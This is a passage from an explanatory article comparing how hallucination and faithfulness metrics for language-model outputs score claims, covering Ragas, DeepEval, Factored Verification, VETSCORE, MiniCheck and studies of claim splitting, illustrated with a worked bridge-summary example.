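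Chan and colleagues' scores may contain many such errors. GPT-5.2's unpersonalized summaries scored 0.976 for claims the judge checked against the abstract, but only 0.642 for background claims it checked against five PubMed snippets. Some of the background claims were probably false, but a true claim that none of the five snippets covered would also score zero, and the published scores don't separate the two.

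Retrieving more text helps with this. Chung and colleagues gave VeriFact's judge 5, 10, 25 or 50 statements from the records. The number of statements affected agreement with clinicians more than any other setting did, and agreement was still rising at 50. Most verdicts stayed the same as the number grew, but those that changed usually moved toward the clinicians' label.

The opposite error is to accept a false claim because a search result seems to support it. Fan and colleagues warn that an ambiguous snippet can cause this error in SAFE. If the Marlow bridge were real and a local website wrongly reported that it had closed for nine weeks, a judge that found only that page would mark claim 5 as supported, and the summary would score 5/6 instead of 4/6.

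Even a closed collection can contain repeated errors. Clinicians sometimes copy old notes into new ones, so a wrong diagnosis can survive in a patient's records after someone has corrected it. VeriFact treats every note as true, and it removes duplicate statements only when the wording is identical. A mistake that appears in several notes with slightly different wording could therefore look like several pieces of evidence. Dates might help a judge prefer the correction, but listing the statements by date worked no better than listing them by relevance.

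Longer searches can make this second error more likely, since each extra page may repeat the mistake. HalluHard's planner can collect up to 25 candidate sources for a claim. If 2% of pages on a topic repeated a false claim, independently of one another, the chance of finding at least one of them would be about 10% with five pages and 40% with 25. Whether that leads to a wrong verdict depends on how the judge weighs a poor page against better ones. Under HalluHard's legal prompt, the judge should prefer official court websites and established legal databases.

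### Real sources that don't license the claim

In law, even an authentic, accurate source can be the wrong evidence. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (Taranukhin and Shwartz, 2026) gives the example of someone who has lost a federal civil case against the US Department of Veterans Affairs and asks whether they have 30 days to appeal. A model answers yes and cites Federal Rule of Appellate Procedure 4(a)(1)(A). That rule is real and does set a 30-day deadline for appeals, but the next provision gives 60 days when a federal agency is a party. Someone who relied on this answer on day 40 might give up an appeal they could still file.

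HalluHard's judge would probably pass this claim, because its legal prompt has it check that the authority exists and matches the model's description of it, but not that the authority applies to the user's case.

Taranukhin and Shwartz propose judging each claim together with its source and the legal context, which includes the jurisdiction, the date and the stage of the case. The source warrants the claim only if it meets five conditions:

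- It exists.
- It supports the claim.
- It applies in this context.
- It is current.
- It has the legal status that the answer gives it.

Better retrieval would solve part of this problem. A judge given both provisions and the user's question should find that the 60-day rule applies. Better retrieval would help less when the source states the claim outright but has no legal force. *Planned Parenthood v. Casey* held that abortion restrictions are unconstitutional if they impose an undue burden, and an ordinary judge could mark that claim "supported" even though the Supreme Court has since overruled the case. A dissenting opinion or a ruling from another jurisdiction can mislead a judge in the same way.

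*LexAgentHallu* (2026), a benchmark for legal agents, also separates these errors from invented sources. One category covers real sources that a model misdescribes or applies to the wrong case. Another covers mistakes about which law takes precedence, such as using a local regulation to override a higher statute.

Taranukhin and Shwartz also propose weighting errors by the harm they could do, whereas FActScore weights all claims equally. Suppose an answer contains nine correct background claims, weighted 1 each, and a wrong deadline, weighted 5 (the weights are invented). The plain error rate is 1/10, or 10%, while the weighted rate is 5/14, or 36%.

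The evidence for the proposal is still limited. Taranukhin and Shwartz wrote six legal questions and three answers to each, including one that applied a default rule and cited a real, relevant source. Five of the six default answers failed the warrant test. But Taranukhin and Shwartz designed the questions to produce such failures, and no model wrote the answers, so the result doesn't show how often real systems make these errors.

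Checking for warrant also takes a lot of expert time. Taranukhin and Shwartz estimate 125 to 250 hours for a benchmark of 250 questions. A language model could suggest the labels, but they want a legal expert to confirm those for high-risk claims, because automated judges can make the same mistakes as the systems they check. They accept that their case would be weaker if the extra labels rarely changed the results of existing metrics on answers from real systems.

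## Ragas and DeepEval: turning verdicts into a score

A rule has to turn the judge's verdicts into a score, and developers often take that rule from a library instead of writing their own. Ragas and DeepEval are open-source libraries for testing systems that use retrieval-augmented generation, in which a program searches a collection of documents and gives the passages it finds to a language model to answer from. Both libraries have a "faithfulness" metric that splits an answer into claims and reports the share that pass. A claim that the passages don't mention fails under Ragas's rule but passes under DeepEval's default rule.

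### Ragas and the support rule

Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, used two prompts, with GPT-3.5 as the judge. The first gives the judge a question and an answer and asks it to "create one or more statements from each sentence". The second lists all of these statements next to the retrieved passages. The judge explains each one briefly, decides whether the passages support it, and gives its yes-or-no verdicts in order at the end. The score is

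> faithfulness = claims that the passages support ÷ all claims

This is FActScore's formula for a single response, with retrieved passages in place of Wikipedia. The bridge summary scores 4/6, or 0.67. Because there are only two verdicts, the wrong closure and the unmentioned award lower the score equally.

The library's current documentation, Ragas' *Faithfulness*, keeps this rule, but one of its examples shows that the score can depend on how strictly the judge interprets "support". In the example, the answer gives the date of the first Super Bowl. The only retrieved passage gives the date of the "First AFL–NFL World Championship Game" and never uses the words "Super Bowl". The answer still scores 1.0 because the judge treats the two names as referring to the same game. A judge that required the names to match could have given it zero.

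### Ragas's test on 50 Wikipedia pages

Es and colleagues tested the metric on 50 Wikipedia pages about events since the start of 2022, after the model's training data ended. For each page, ChatGPT wrote a question and answered it twice, once with the page's introduction in the prompt and once without. Two people chose the more faithful answer in each pair, and they agreed about 95% of the time.

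Ragas's scores matched human judgments of which answer was more faithful in 95% of pairs. ChatGPT's judgments matched in 72% of pairs when it graded each answer for faithfulness from 0 to 10, and in 54%, barely better than chance, when it saw both answers and picked one.

These pairs were easy, though. Without the introduction, ChatGPT had to answer questions about events missing from its training data, so most of its specific claims probably had no support. The metric only had to distinguish an answer based on the page from one that was mostly guesswork, so its results on these pairs are weak evidence that it would detect "weeks" in place of "days".

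The comparison may also be unfair to the direct grade. Es and colleagues broke ties at random, and two answers can easily get the same grade out of 10. If the grades had tied on 56% of pairs and been right on all the others, the expected accuracy would have been 72%. They don't report how many ties there were. G-Eval's probability weighting would likely have broken most of them.

### A Ragas-style judge and two annotators

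A later paper, *ragR* (Rehman, Lu and colleagues, 2026), rebuilt four Ragas metrics in the programming language R and tested them on 30 questions about each of three documents: an anatomy textbook, a UNESCO policy brief on social media, and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers, split them into 383 claims and judged each claim. Two people then labeled the same claims for comparison.

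| | Anatomy | Policy brief | Alice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 131 | 175 | 77 |
| Agreement, judge and people | 90.1% | 93.1% | 90.3% |
| Agreement, the two people | 95.4% | 95.4% | 96.1% |
| Kappa, judge and people | 0.257 | −0.010 | 0.303 |
| Kappa, the two people | 0.604 | 0.615 | 0.749 |
| Mean faithfulness, judge | 0.833 | 0.983 | 0.889 |
| Mean faithfulness, people | 0.917 | 0.952 | 0.906 |

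Cohen's kappa corrects agreement for chance, so 0 means the agreement expected by chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Kappa can be very low even when raw agreement is high. Suppose a person flags 5 of 100 claims as unsupported and a judge flags 4 different ones. They agree on 91 claims, but kappa is about −0.05 because they flagged none of the same claims.

Rehman and colleagues describe the agreement as very strong, and they correctly point out that when nearly every claim is supported, kappa depends almost entirely on the few that aren't. But the two people labeled the same lopsided set and still reached kappas of 0.60 to 0.75. So the judge was much worse than a person at finding unsupported claims, and finding them is the main reason to run the metric.

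The clearest case is the policy brief, where the judge's mean score was within about three points of the human mean even though the judge and the human raters seldom flagged the same claims. FActScore's LLaMA judge had the same problem, with false alarms and misses that roughly canceled out. This test had few unsupported claims, and a stronger judge than GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, might do better.

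### DeepEval and the contradiction rule

In DeepEval's *Faithfulness* documentation, a claim counts as truthful if it "does not contradict any facts" in the retrieved passages. DeepEvalEx's *Faithfulness Metric*, the documentation for a version of DeepEval in the programming language Elixir, sets out the steps:

1. The judge lists the facts in the retrieved passages, which the library calls "truths".
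2. It lists the claims in the answer.
3. It labels each claim "yes" (supported), "no" (contradicted) or "idk" (not mentioned).
4. The score is the number of "yes" and "idk" verdicts divided by the number of claims.

The bridge summary therefore scores 5/6, or 0.83. Turning on the `penalize_ambiguous_claims` option makes "idk" claims fail, which lowers the score to 0.67. The option's name is a little misleading, since the claim "won a design award" isn't ambiguous.

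The choice of rule can decide whether a text passes a test. DeepEval's default pass mark is 0.5, which the bridge summary clears under either rule. But the code example in the documentation uses 0.7, which the summary would clear under the contradiction rule but not under the support rule. DeepEval also has a strict mode that turns any score short of perfect into zero, so the bridge summary would fail. If the summary gave the closure correctly and kept the claim about the award, strict mode would give it full marks unless the user had also turned on the penalty.

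Another option limits the judge's list of truths to the most important ones. If the limit cut the nine-day closure, the judge would have nothing to compare "nine weeks" with, so the verdict should change from "no" to "idk" and the score would rise to 6/6. Under the contradiction rule, a shorter list of truths can hide errors but shouldn't create false alarms. With the penalty on, it can create false alarms, because a supported claim would fail if the limit cut the £42 million cost from the list.

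DeepEval's documentation is inconsistent about the rule. According to the FAQ on the same page, "a real-world truth absent from the retrieved text still counts as unfaithful", but this is true only with the penalty on. Confident AI's *Faithfulness*, the page for the hosted version run by DeepEval's maker, also describes a count of claims "supported by the retrieved context". Someone who read only those descriptions would expect the bridge summary to score 0.67, but it would score 0.83.

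### High scores without a source

Under the contradiction rule, a system can score well because its search found nothing useful. *Benchmarking Retrieval Strategies for Biomedical Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Bal and Puhan, 2026) used DeepEval to compare five search methods on 250 biomedical questions. GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and judged them. Mean faithfulness was between 0.893 and 0.902 for all five methods, and 0.978 when GPT-4o-mini answered with no retrieved passages.

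Bal and Puhan call the higher figure an artifact, because an answer can't contradict passages that don't exist. Some of these answers may also have been refusals, since the prompt told the model to say when the documents gave insufficient evidence. Under the support rule, any claim made without passages would fail.

The result also undercuts their conclusion that their prompt, which told the model to use only the retrieved passages, suppressed hallucination. They take the similar scores across the five methods as a sign of this, but an invented claim passes this metric unless a passage contradicts it, so the scores can't show that the model stuck to the passages.

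Bal and Puhan recommend reading faithfulness alongside answer relevancy, which measures how directly an answer addresses the question. Relevancy exposed the problem in their study, where it was only 0.287 without passages, compared with 0.658 to 0.701 with them. But an answer that a model makes up from memory can be on topic, and it would then score well on both metrics.

Retrieving irrelevant passages can have the same effect as retrieving none. *Known Pitfall in DeepEval Faithfulness Metric*, by the developer eyanpen, describes a detailed answer about mobile networks for which the search had returned only tables of contents. The judge labeled all 20 claims "idk", so the answer scored 1.00. With the penalty on, it would have scored 0.00.

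The penalty can also lower the score of a reasonable summary. In another of eyanpen's examples, the passages detailed a procedure and the answer summed it up in one general sentence. The judge labeled that sentence "idk" because no passage stated the general point. These are one developer's examples, but they fit the checklist result from RAGTruth, where many answers that people had accepted failed when inference was banned.

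### Counting documents instead of claims

DeepEval also has a separate metric called "hallucination", which doesn't extract claims. The judge compares the whole output with each source document and decides whether the two conflict. The formula in DeepEval's *Hallucination* documentation is

> score = documents that the output agrees with ÷ all documents

The award can't lower this score, because no document contradicts it. The closure lowers it by an amount that depends on how the user divides up the source:

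| How the user supplies the bridge source | Documents contradicted | Current score | Score under the earlier formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| As one document | 1 of 1 | 0 | 1 |
| As two halves | 1 of 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| As four sentences | 1 of 4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |

With the default pass mark of 0.5, the summary fails if the source is supplied as one document and passes if it is split into four, although neither text has changed. Adding unrelated documents would raise the score further. A second mistake about the closure wouldn't lower it, because the document it contradicts has already failed.

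The last column is included because DeepEval has reversed its scale. In earlier documentation from Confident AI, the score was the number of contradicted documents divided by the total, so 0 was perfect and the pass mark was a maximum. On the current page, 1 is perfect and the pass mark is a minimum. A "hallucination score" of 0.9 used to be bad and is now good, so anyone comparing results from different versions has to check which formula produced them.

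The Elixir version still uses the older formula. DeepEvalEx's *Hallucination Metric* has two examples in which an answer wrongly dates Einstein's Nobel Prize to 1969. The same mistake scores 0.5 with two source documents and 0.33 with three.

DeepEval recommends this metric only for reference documents that the user trusts, and faithfulness for passages from a search. That advice makes sense, but it doesn't resolve how to divide a trusted document.

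### Taking the lower of two scores

None of these scores falls when a summary leaves something out. DeepEval's *Summarization* metric deals with this by calculating two scores and keeping the lower one:

> summarization = the smaller of alignment and coverage

Alignment measures whether the summary's claims agree with the original text. For coverage, the judge writes five yes-or-no questions about the original, unless the user supplies some. The coverage score is the share of questions that have the same answer in both texts.

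For the Marlow bridge, the questions might be whether it opened in 2019, cost £42 million, has two traffic lanes, has a cycle path and closed for nine days. The summary gives the right answer to all but the last, so coverage is 4/5, or 0.80. According to the page's FAQ, alignment penalizes invented details as well as contradictions, so alignment would be 4/6 and the result 0.67.

The one-line summary that gives only the cost has perfect alignment but answers just one of the five questions. The metric takes the lower of the two scores, so the summary gets 0.20. Averaging them would give 0.60, above the default pass mark of 0.5, because accuracy would make up for the omissions.

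It only partly prevents padding. Adding six truisms to the summary raises its alignment to 10/12 and its overall score from 0.67 to 0.80. The score rises no further because coverage is 0.80.

Users also can't tell from the minimum alone which of the two scores was low, but DeepEval provides both in a score breakdown. According to DeepEval, coverage is less consistent when the judge writes its own questions.

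### Jev: the same metric with a different rule

In September 2026, DeepEval added experimental support for Jev, a TypeSafe AI model that answers questions with a probability, according to the release notes in DeepEval's *2026* (2026). Users can choose between two modes that rely on Jev.

In the hybrid mode, an ordinary language model still extracts the claims, and Jev answers one yes-or-no question about each. A claim counts as truthful if its probability is above 0.65, contradictory if it is below 0.35, and borderline if it is in between. The faithfulness formula stays the same.

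The other mode drops claim extraction. Jev reads the whole answer with the passages and responds to three items:

- Every factual claim has support in the passages (weight 2).
- No claim contradicts the passages (weight 1).
- How much of the answer is grounded in the passages, on a scale (weight 1).

The score is the weighted average, with half of the weight on the strict form of the support rule, which gives a "no" if any claim is unsupported. The table compares this with the default, assuming that Jev answers correctly with full confidence and that its third answer equals the share of supported claims.

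| Text | Default mode | Jev alone |
|---|---|---|
| Bridge summary | 0.83 | 0.17 |
| Bridge summary with the closure corrected | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| Answer with no support and no contradictions | 1.00 | 0.25 |

All three texts pass the default threshold in one mode and fail it in the other. A developer who switched modes to save money could mistake the failures for a drop in quality.

For summaries, the change can raise the score instead, because a weighted average replaces the minimum. Jev gets one item on accuracy (weight 2), one on whether the summary covers the main points (weight 1), and one on how much of the important information it keeps (weight 1). If the answers for the one-line summary were 1, 0 and 0.2, it would score 0.55 and pass, whereas the minimum would give it 0.20. Supplying assessment questions would lower the weighted score, since each question adds an item with weight 1.

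### Multiplying the claims' probabilities

Averages treat one bad claim in a long text as a minor flaw. George and Stuhlmüller (2023), in *Factored Verification*, instead estimated the probability that an entire summary is correct. They worked at Elicit, a company that makes a research assistant. Their method splits a summary into claims, gets a probability that each one is correct, and multiplies:

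> P(summary) = P(claim 1) × P(claim 2) × … × P(claim n)

A summary counts as hallucinated if the product is on the wrong side of a cut-off, which they set using 1,000 labeled examples.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the judge gives each of the four supported bridge claims a probability of 0.95, the nine-week closure 0.05 and the award 0.20. The product of the six probabilities is 0.95⁴ × 0.05 × 0.20, or about 0.008. Their average is 0.675, almost the same as the score under the support rule.

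The product also falls when every claim in a text is supported, because each claim's probability of being supported is still slightly below 1. The table shows the product for such texts.

| Number of claims | Each claim at 0.95 | Each claim at 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.96 |
| 10 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 0.36 | 0.82 |
| 60 | 0.05 | 0.55 |

In the FActScore comparison, GPT-4's biographies had about 60 claims each. Multiplying scores of 0.95 per claim would give a flawless biography of that length about 0.05. A five-claim summary with one plain error would score about the same (0.95⁴ × 0.05, or 0.04), so no single cut-off could separate good texts from bad ones across both lengths.

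Part of the problem is that George and Stuhlmüller assumed, for simplicity, that claims are correct or incorrect independently of one another. If a summary gives the bridge's cost twice, the second mention adds no new risk of error, but it still multiplies the score by 0.95. Splitting claims more finely lowers the score in the same way.

### What Factored Verification found

George and Stuhlmüller tested the method on 4,000 items from HaluEval, a benchmark that pairs each document with one faithful summary and one that contains a subtle hallucination. The table gives the accuracy of each method.

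| Method | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Direct verdict after some examples | 58.5% | 30.9% |
| Reasoning, then a verdict on the whole summary | 61.2% | 75.5% |
| Listing and checking the claims in one prompt | 63.3% | not tested |
| Factored Verification | 71.2% | 76.2% |

Checking each claim in its own prompt raised ChatGPT's accuracy by ten points over the reasoning prompt, but most of that gain disappeared when a single prompt covered both listing and checking the claims. The separate prompts therefore seem to have mattered more than splitting the text. Ragas falls between these two setups, extracting the claims in one prompt and checking them all together in another.

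These results are weak evidence for multiplying probabilities. ChatGPT didn't provide token probabilities at the time, so George and Stuhlmüller counted its verdicts as 0 or 1. The product of zeros and ones is just the strict rule. Only GPT-4 supplied real probabilities, and its lead of 0.7 points over the reasoning prompt is small enough to be chance. (They suspected that GPT-4's 30.9% came from quirks in the benchmark's own prompt.)

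For each of 200 questions, they then had four models summarize what eight paper abstracts, taken together, say about it. This time they counted unsupported sentences instead of multiplying. Padding can't improve a count the way it can improve a percentage. The bridge summary has two hallucinations with or without the truisms.

When they checked about 100 of GPT-4's verdicts themselves, they agreed with every "supported" verdict but only 66% of the "unsupported" ones. So they multiplied all the counts by two-thirds, which gave 0.62 hallucinations per summary for ChatGPT, 0.84 for GPT-4, 1.55 for Claude 2 and 1.57 for Claude Instant.

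I wouldn't read much into the ranking, because the order of the first two models depends on the judge. With GPT-4 as judge, the uncorrected counts were 1.55 for GPT-4's summaries and 0.89 for ChatGPT's. With ChatGPT as judge, they were 0.84 and 0.97. George and Stuhlmüller averaged over both judges for these two models but used only ChatGPT to judge the Claude models. The two-thirds correction also came from GPT-4's verdicts, and ChatGPT may have had a different rate of false alarms.

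The verdicts were still useful for revising summaries. When the models rewrote their summaries using a critique of each unsupported sentence, GPT-4's corrected count fell from 0.84 to 0.46. When GPT-4 instead critiqued its own summary as a whole and revised it, the uncorrected count rose from 1.55 to 2.13.

### Weighting claims by possible harm

Taranukhin and Shwartz proposed weighting legal errors by the harm they could do. Kartáč, Tovarys and colleagues (2026), in *VETSCORE*, built a metric that does something similar for veterinary answers. The answers quote excerpts from their sources. One prompt has the judge decide whether the excerpts support each claim, and another has it rate how much harm the claim could do if it were wrong and a vet acted on it. The ratings run from 1 (no clinical consequence) to 5 (direct patient harm). The score is

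> score = 1 − (total weight of unsupported claims ÷ total weight of all claims), where weight = rating^2.426

Kartáč and colleagues chose the exponent so that, if all five ratings were equally common, claims rated 5 would carry half the total weight. A claim rated 5 weighs about 50 times as much as one rated 1.

Suppose someone rates the bridge claims 1 for the opening date, 2 each for the cost, lanes and cycle path, 3 for the closure and 1 for the award. The weights are about 1, 5.4, 5.4, 5.4, 14.4 and 1, and the score is 1 − 15.4/32.5, or 0.53. If they rated the cost 3 and the closure 1 instead, the same verdicts would give a score of 1 − 2/28.1, or 0.93.

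Agreement among raters therefore matters, and it was only moderate. Veterinary students and practitioners labeled 4,986 claims from six models' answers, with three people labeling each claim. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.623 for whether the excerpts supported a claim and 0.462 for the harm ratings.

To test the metric, Kartáč and colleagues put the experts' labels through the same formula and compared the results with the judge's. They also tried leaving out the judge's harm ratings and using its verdicts alone. These are the Spearman correlations for Gemini 3.6 Flash, the judge that agreed best with the experts on support:

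| Score | Verdicts and harm ratings | Verdicts alone |
|---|---|---|
| Share of risk supported, per passage | 0.760 | 0.770 |
| Share of risk supported, per answer | 0.772 | 0.788 |
| Total unsupported risk, per passage | 0.740 | 0.666 |

For the two scores that are shares, ignoring harm came slightly closer to the experts' risk-weighted results than estimating it did, probably partly because most passages are about a sentence long. If all or none of a passage's claims are supported, its share is 1 or 0 whatever the weights. The harm ratings helped only with the total, which isn't divided by the weight of all the claims and so still reflects how much unsupported risk a passage contains.

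So for a product that warns vets about dangerous passages, the total looks more useful than the share. But the experiment can't show whether the formula matches how dangerous a vet would find a passage, because the experts only supplied the labels that went into the formula and never rated whole passages.

### Six rules on four texts

The last comparison applies each rule to the bridge summary and three other texts. The second is the same summary with 54 supported claims added, the third has six claims the source doesn't mention, and the fourth has 60 supported claims. The probabilities are 0.95 for a supported claim, 0.05 for a contradicted one and 0.20 for one the source doesn't mention. The bridge claims have the first set of harm ratings above, and each added claim has a rating of 2.

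| Rule | Bridge summary | With 54 good claims added | Six unmentioned claims | 60 good claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Support rule, average | 0.67 | 0.97 | 0 | 1 |
| Contradiction rule, average | 0.83 | 0.98 | 1 | 1 |
| Strict support rule | Fail | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Product of probabilities | 0.008 | 0.0005 | 0.00006 | 0.05 |
| Lowest probability | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Weighted by harm | 0.53 | 0.95 | 0 | 1 |

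Adding correct claims leaves the two errors with almost no effect on the averages, including the harm-weighted average. Averaging is reasonable for comparing how often two models make mistakes, but it is a poor way to decide whether to show a user a particular answer, because the user may rely on a wrong claim however many correct ones surround it.

For that decision, the lowest probability seems better than the product. A single bad claim lowers it, but a long text doesn't score low just because every claim is slightly doubtful. It ignores the number of errors, which is why six unmentioned claims score higher than the bridge summary. It also depends entirely on the judge's lowest verdict, so, like the strict rule, it is more prone to false alarms on longer texts.

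## MiniCheck: testing whether splitting helps

Most of the methods so far assume that a judge makes fewer mistakes on short claims than on whole sentences. Tang, Laban and Durrett (2024), in *MiniCheck*, tested that assumption and found that splitting made almost no difference to GPT-4's accuracy. They wanted to replace the large judge with a small trained model, also called MiniCheck, which decides whether a source supports everything in a sentence.

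One of the paper's examples shows why whole sentences are hard to check. A model summarized an interview by writing that some airlines say weather and labor problems are beyond their control, but that experts disagree. That sentence makes four claims, and one has no support, because the expert in the interview accepts that airlines can't control the weather and disputes only the labor problems. A checker that reads the sentence whole still has to consider all four claims and combine remarks from different parts of the interview.

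### How Tang and colleagues made the training data

Few existing datasets contained examples like this, so Tang and colleagues had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produce them:

1. GPT-3.5 splits a human-written statement into claims.
2. For each claim, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination.
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all of these sentences. This document supports the statement.
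4. GPT-4 writes the document again with one sentence left out. If a further check confirms that the claim has lost its support, this version becomes an example of an unsupported statement.

For the statement "The Marlow bridge opened in May 2019 and cost £42 million", the two sentences about the opening might be "The bridge opened a day after the Carver tunnel" and "The Carver tunnel opened on 2 May 2019." Without the second sentence, the document no longer shows when the bridge opened. Both versions of the document still support the shorter statement "The Marlow bridge cost £42 million", and Tang and colleagues also added shorter statements like this to the training data. The training data therefore contains nearly identical pairs with opposite labels, which should teach the model to check every claim in a sentence.

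A second set of examples starts from real documents. GPT-4 summarizes each third of a document in one sentence. Tang and colleagues then remove one sentence at a time from that third and record which claims lose their support.

The two sets contain only 14,000 examples. The best version of MiniCheck, which has 770 million parameters, was also trained on 21,000 examples from an existing entailment dataset. AlignScore, the strongest earlier checker of this kind, was trained on 4.7 million examples.

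### Accuracy and cost on LLM-AggreFact

To compare checkers, Tang and colleagues combined ten human-labeled datasets into a benchmark called LLM-AggreFact. It covers news and dialogue summaries, answers from search engines, and statements from Wikipedia. Each item is labeled supported or unsupported. Every checker used a fixed cut-off instead of one tuned to each dataset. The costs below are for the whole test set of about 13,000 items.

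| Checker | Balanced accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | $107 |
| MiniCheck | 74.7% | $0.24 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 74.1% | $165 |
| AlignScore | 70.4% | $0.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 69.6% | $4.75 |

On average, MiniCheck nearly matched GPT-4 for less than a four-hundredth of the price. That price covers only computing time, at $0.80 per GPU-hour, and leaves out the cost of using GPT-4 to write the training data. The scores differed more on some datasets. GPT-4 led by eight points on the Wikipedia statements, while MiniCheck led by seven on one of the sets of search-engine answers. On ExpertQA, which has answers to questions written by experts, both scored about 59%, not far above chance.

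These results are from 2024. The benchmark now has a public leaderboard with an eleventh dataset, and Bespoke Labs' undated documentation page, *Bespoke MiniCheck*, ranks a 7-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck first, with 77.4%. But the leaderboard's launch post, LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, lists competitors such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1, which are also from 2024. So the 77.4% is not good evidence that a small checker can match the best judges of 2026.

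### The splitting test

Tang and colleagues then split each item into claims, usually two to four, and had the same checkers judge each claim. They used the strict rule to combine the verdicts for each item. One dataset already consisted of single claims, so they left it as it was.

| Checker | Unsplit | Split | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | 75.6% | +0.3 |
| MiniCheck | 74.7% | 73.3% | −1.4 |
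| AlignScore | 70.4% | 71.5% | +1.1 |
| SummaC, averaging version | 67.9% | 69.1% | +1.2 |
| QAFactEval | 66.5% | 64.6% | −1.9 |
| SummaC, trained version | 62.1% | 58.8% | −3.3 |

Splitting raised the cost of using GPT-4 from $107 to $212, and across datasets it multiplied time and cost by two to four. Tang and colleagues recommend not splitting until someone shows that it clearly improves accuracy. Rewriting sentences to add missing context didn't help either. GPT-4 changed between 11% and 57% of the sentences in the datasets where this applied, but no checker's average improved.

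The result for GPT-4 fits George and Stuhlmüller's experiment, in which checking claims separately helped ChatGPT much more than GPT-4. MiniCheck may have done worse with splitting because it had already been trained to look for the separate claims in a sentence.

Most of the items were single sentences or short summaries, so the test doesn't show that a judge could check a long biography in one go. Splitting has uses besides accuracy. It shows which part of a sentence is wrong, whereas MiniCheck gives a single verdict. Tang and colleagues also think a system may still need to split sentences to search for evidence.

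### When splitting pays

Splitting makes each decision easier but requires more decisions. Suppose a checker that reads three-claim sentences whole wrongly flags 10% of the good ones and misses 30% of the bad ones, for a balanced accuracy of 80%. On single claims, it wrongly flags 5% of the good ones and misses 20% of the bad ones. These rates are invented, and the errors are assumed to be independent. The table shows the results under the strict rule if each bad sentence contains one bad claim.

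| | Good sentences passed | Bad sentences caught | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsplit | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| Split into 3 claims | 86% | 82% | 84% |
| Split into 9 claims | 63% | 87% | 75% |

Splitting into three claims helps, but splitting the same sentence into nine makes the checker worse than if it had read the sentence whole.

Mistakes in splitting add to the errors, though the effect may be small with a good extractor. Kartáč and colleagues examined 120 splits of veterinary answers and found faults in 11, mostly slight shifts of meaning or incomplete splitting. Correcting the faulty splits changed their scores by 0.07 on average, or 0.006 averaged over all 120.

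*The Alignment Bottleneck in Decomposition-Based Claim Verification* (Akhter, Ruggeri and colleagues, 2026) reports that *Decomposition Dilemmas*, a 2024 study of this trade-off, found that the outcome depends on the splitting method and the evidence given with each claim. Later experiments have tested both factors.

### Fitting claim size to the checker

Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025) found in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification* that different checkers do best with claims of different sizes. One of their checkers, a small Llama model with retrieved passages, was most confident about claims with two facts rather than one.

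Dynamic decomposition trains a small network to decide whether to split a claim in two. The network repeats this for each new claim until it decides to split no further. It learns from the change in the checker's confidence, because the new claims have no labels to check the verdicts against. Confidence here is the gap between the probabilities the checker gives to "true" and "false". In the paper's data, confidence and accuracy had a correlation of 0.88.

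The method raised accuracy by an average of 12 percentage points over fixed splitting prompts. But Lu and colleagues built their test items by merging FActScore's claims in pairs, and their checkers had only 3 to 8 billion parameters, so the gain may not hold for ordinary text or stronger checkers.

In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained the splitter, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They rewarded it when its claims led the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck to the right verdict, and also when another model judged the claims well formed. The table gives averages over six test settings. Macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for supported and unsupported items.

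| Splitter | Claims per item | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore's prompt | 22.9 | 65.5% |
| Dynamic decomposition | 1.7 | 65.9% |
| VeriScore's prompt | 8.3 | 69.8% |
| Trained splitter | 8.1 | 71.8% |

The finest splitting did worst. On ChatGPT's biographies, FActScore's prompt split items built from two facts into about 11 claims each, and balanced accuracy was 72.6%. VeriScore's prompt split them into about three claims each, and balanced accuracy with the same checker was 82.3%. The low score for dynamic decomposition is harder to interpret because it used a different checker, the one from its own paper. Training the splitter improved on VeriScore's prompt by only two points, so most of the benefit seems to come from avoiding very fine splits.

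### Giving each claim its own evidence

Akhter and colleagues studied what happens when each claim comes with its own evidence. They took 399 complex rumors posted on Twitter during five news events, along with articles published within two days of each event. They split the rumors into 1,169 claims. Annotators gave a verdict on each claim and marked the sentences in the articles that justified it. Qwen3-14B, an open model, then judged whether each rumor was true or false.

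The model's macro-F1 was 0.564 when it judged the rumors without splitting them. The table shows its scores with splitting, by the evidence used and whether the prompt included a verdict for each claim.

| Verdicts in the prompt | Same articles for every claim | Own evidence for each claim |
|---|---|---|
| From people | 0.587 | 0.627 |
| None | 0.581 | 0.549 |
| From Qwen3-14B | 0.434 | 0.596 |

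The largest gain was 0.06, but it depended on telling the model which claims were true. With the same evidence but without these verdicts, macro-F1 fell slightly below the unsplit score, though balanced accuracy rose from 0.607 to 0.622. When the model produced the verdicts, macro-F1 was 0.596, with a standard deviation of 0.036 between runs, so the gain over the unsplit score could easily be noise. People also selected the evidence, which a working system would have to do itself.

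Two other datasets had no evidence for individual claims, so the model received the same evidence for every claim and received no verdicts. On MMM-Fact, which covers many topics and gives several sources for each item, splitting lowered macro-F1 from 0.755 to 0.688. On COVID-Fact the drop was 0.01, which was not statistically significant.

Studies of claims about numbers also disagree. *QuanTemp* (2024) reports that splitting improved macro-F1 by 31.6%, although some methods split claims too finely and got the verdict wrong as a result. In *Think Right, Not More* (2025), the checker was a language model that reasoned through each claim several times, and splitting lowered its accuracy. Some sub-questions were about side issues and misled the model. The repeated attempts also already covered different aspects of a claim, so splitting could add little.

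### CREDENCE and HallDetect

Two systems from 2026 report clear gains from splitting, but neither experiment isolates the effect well.

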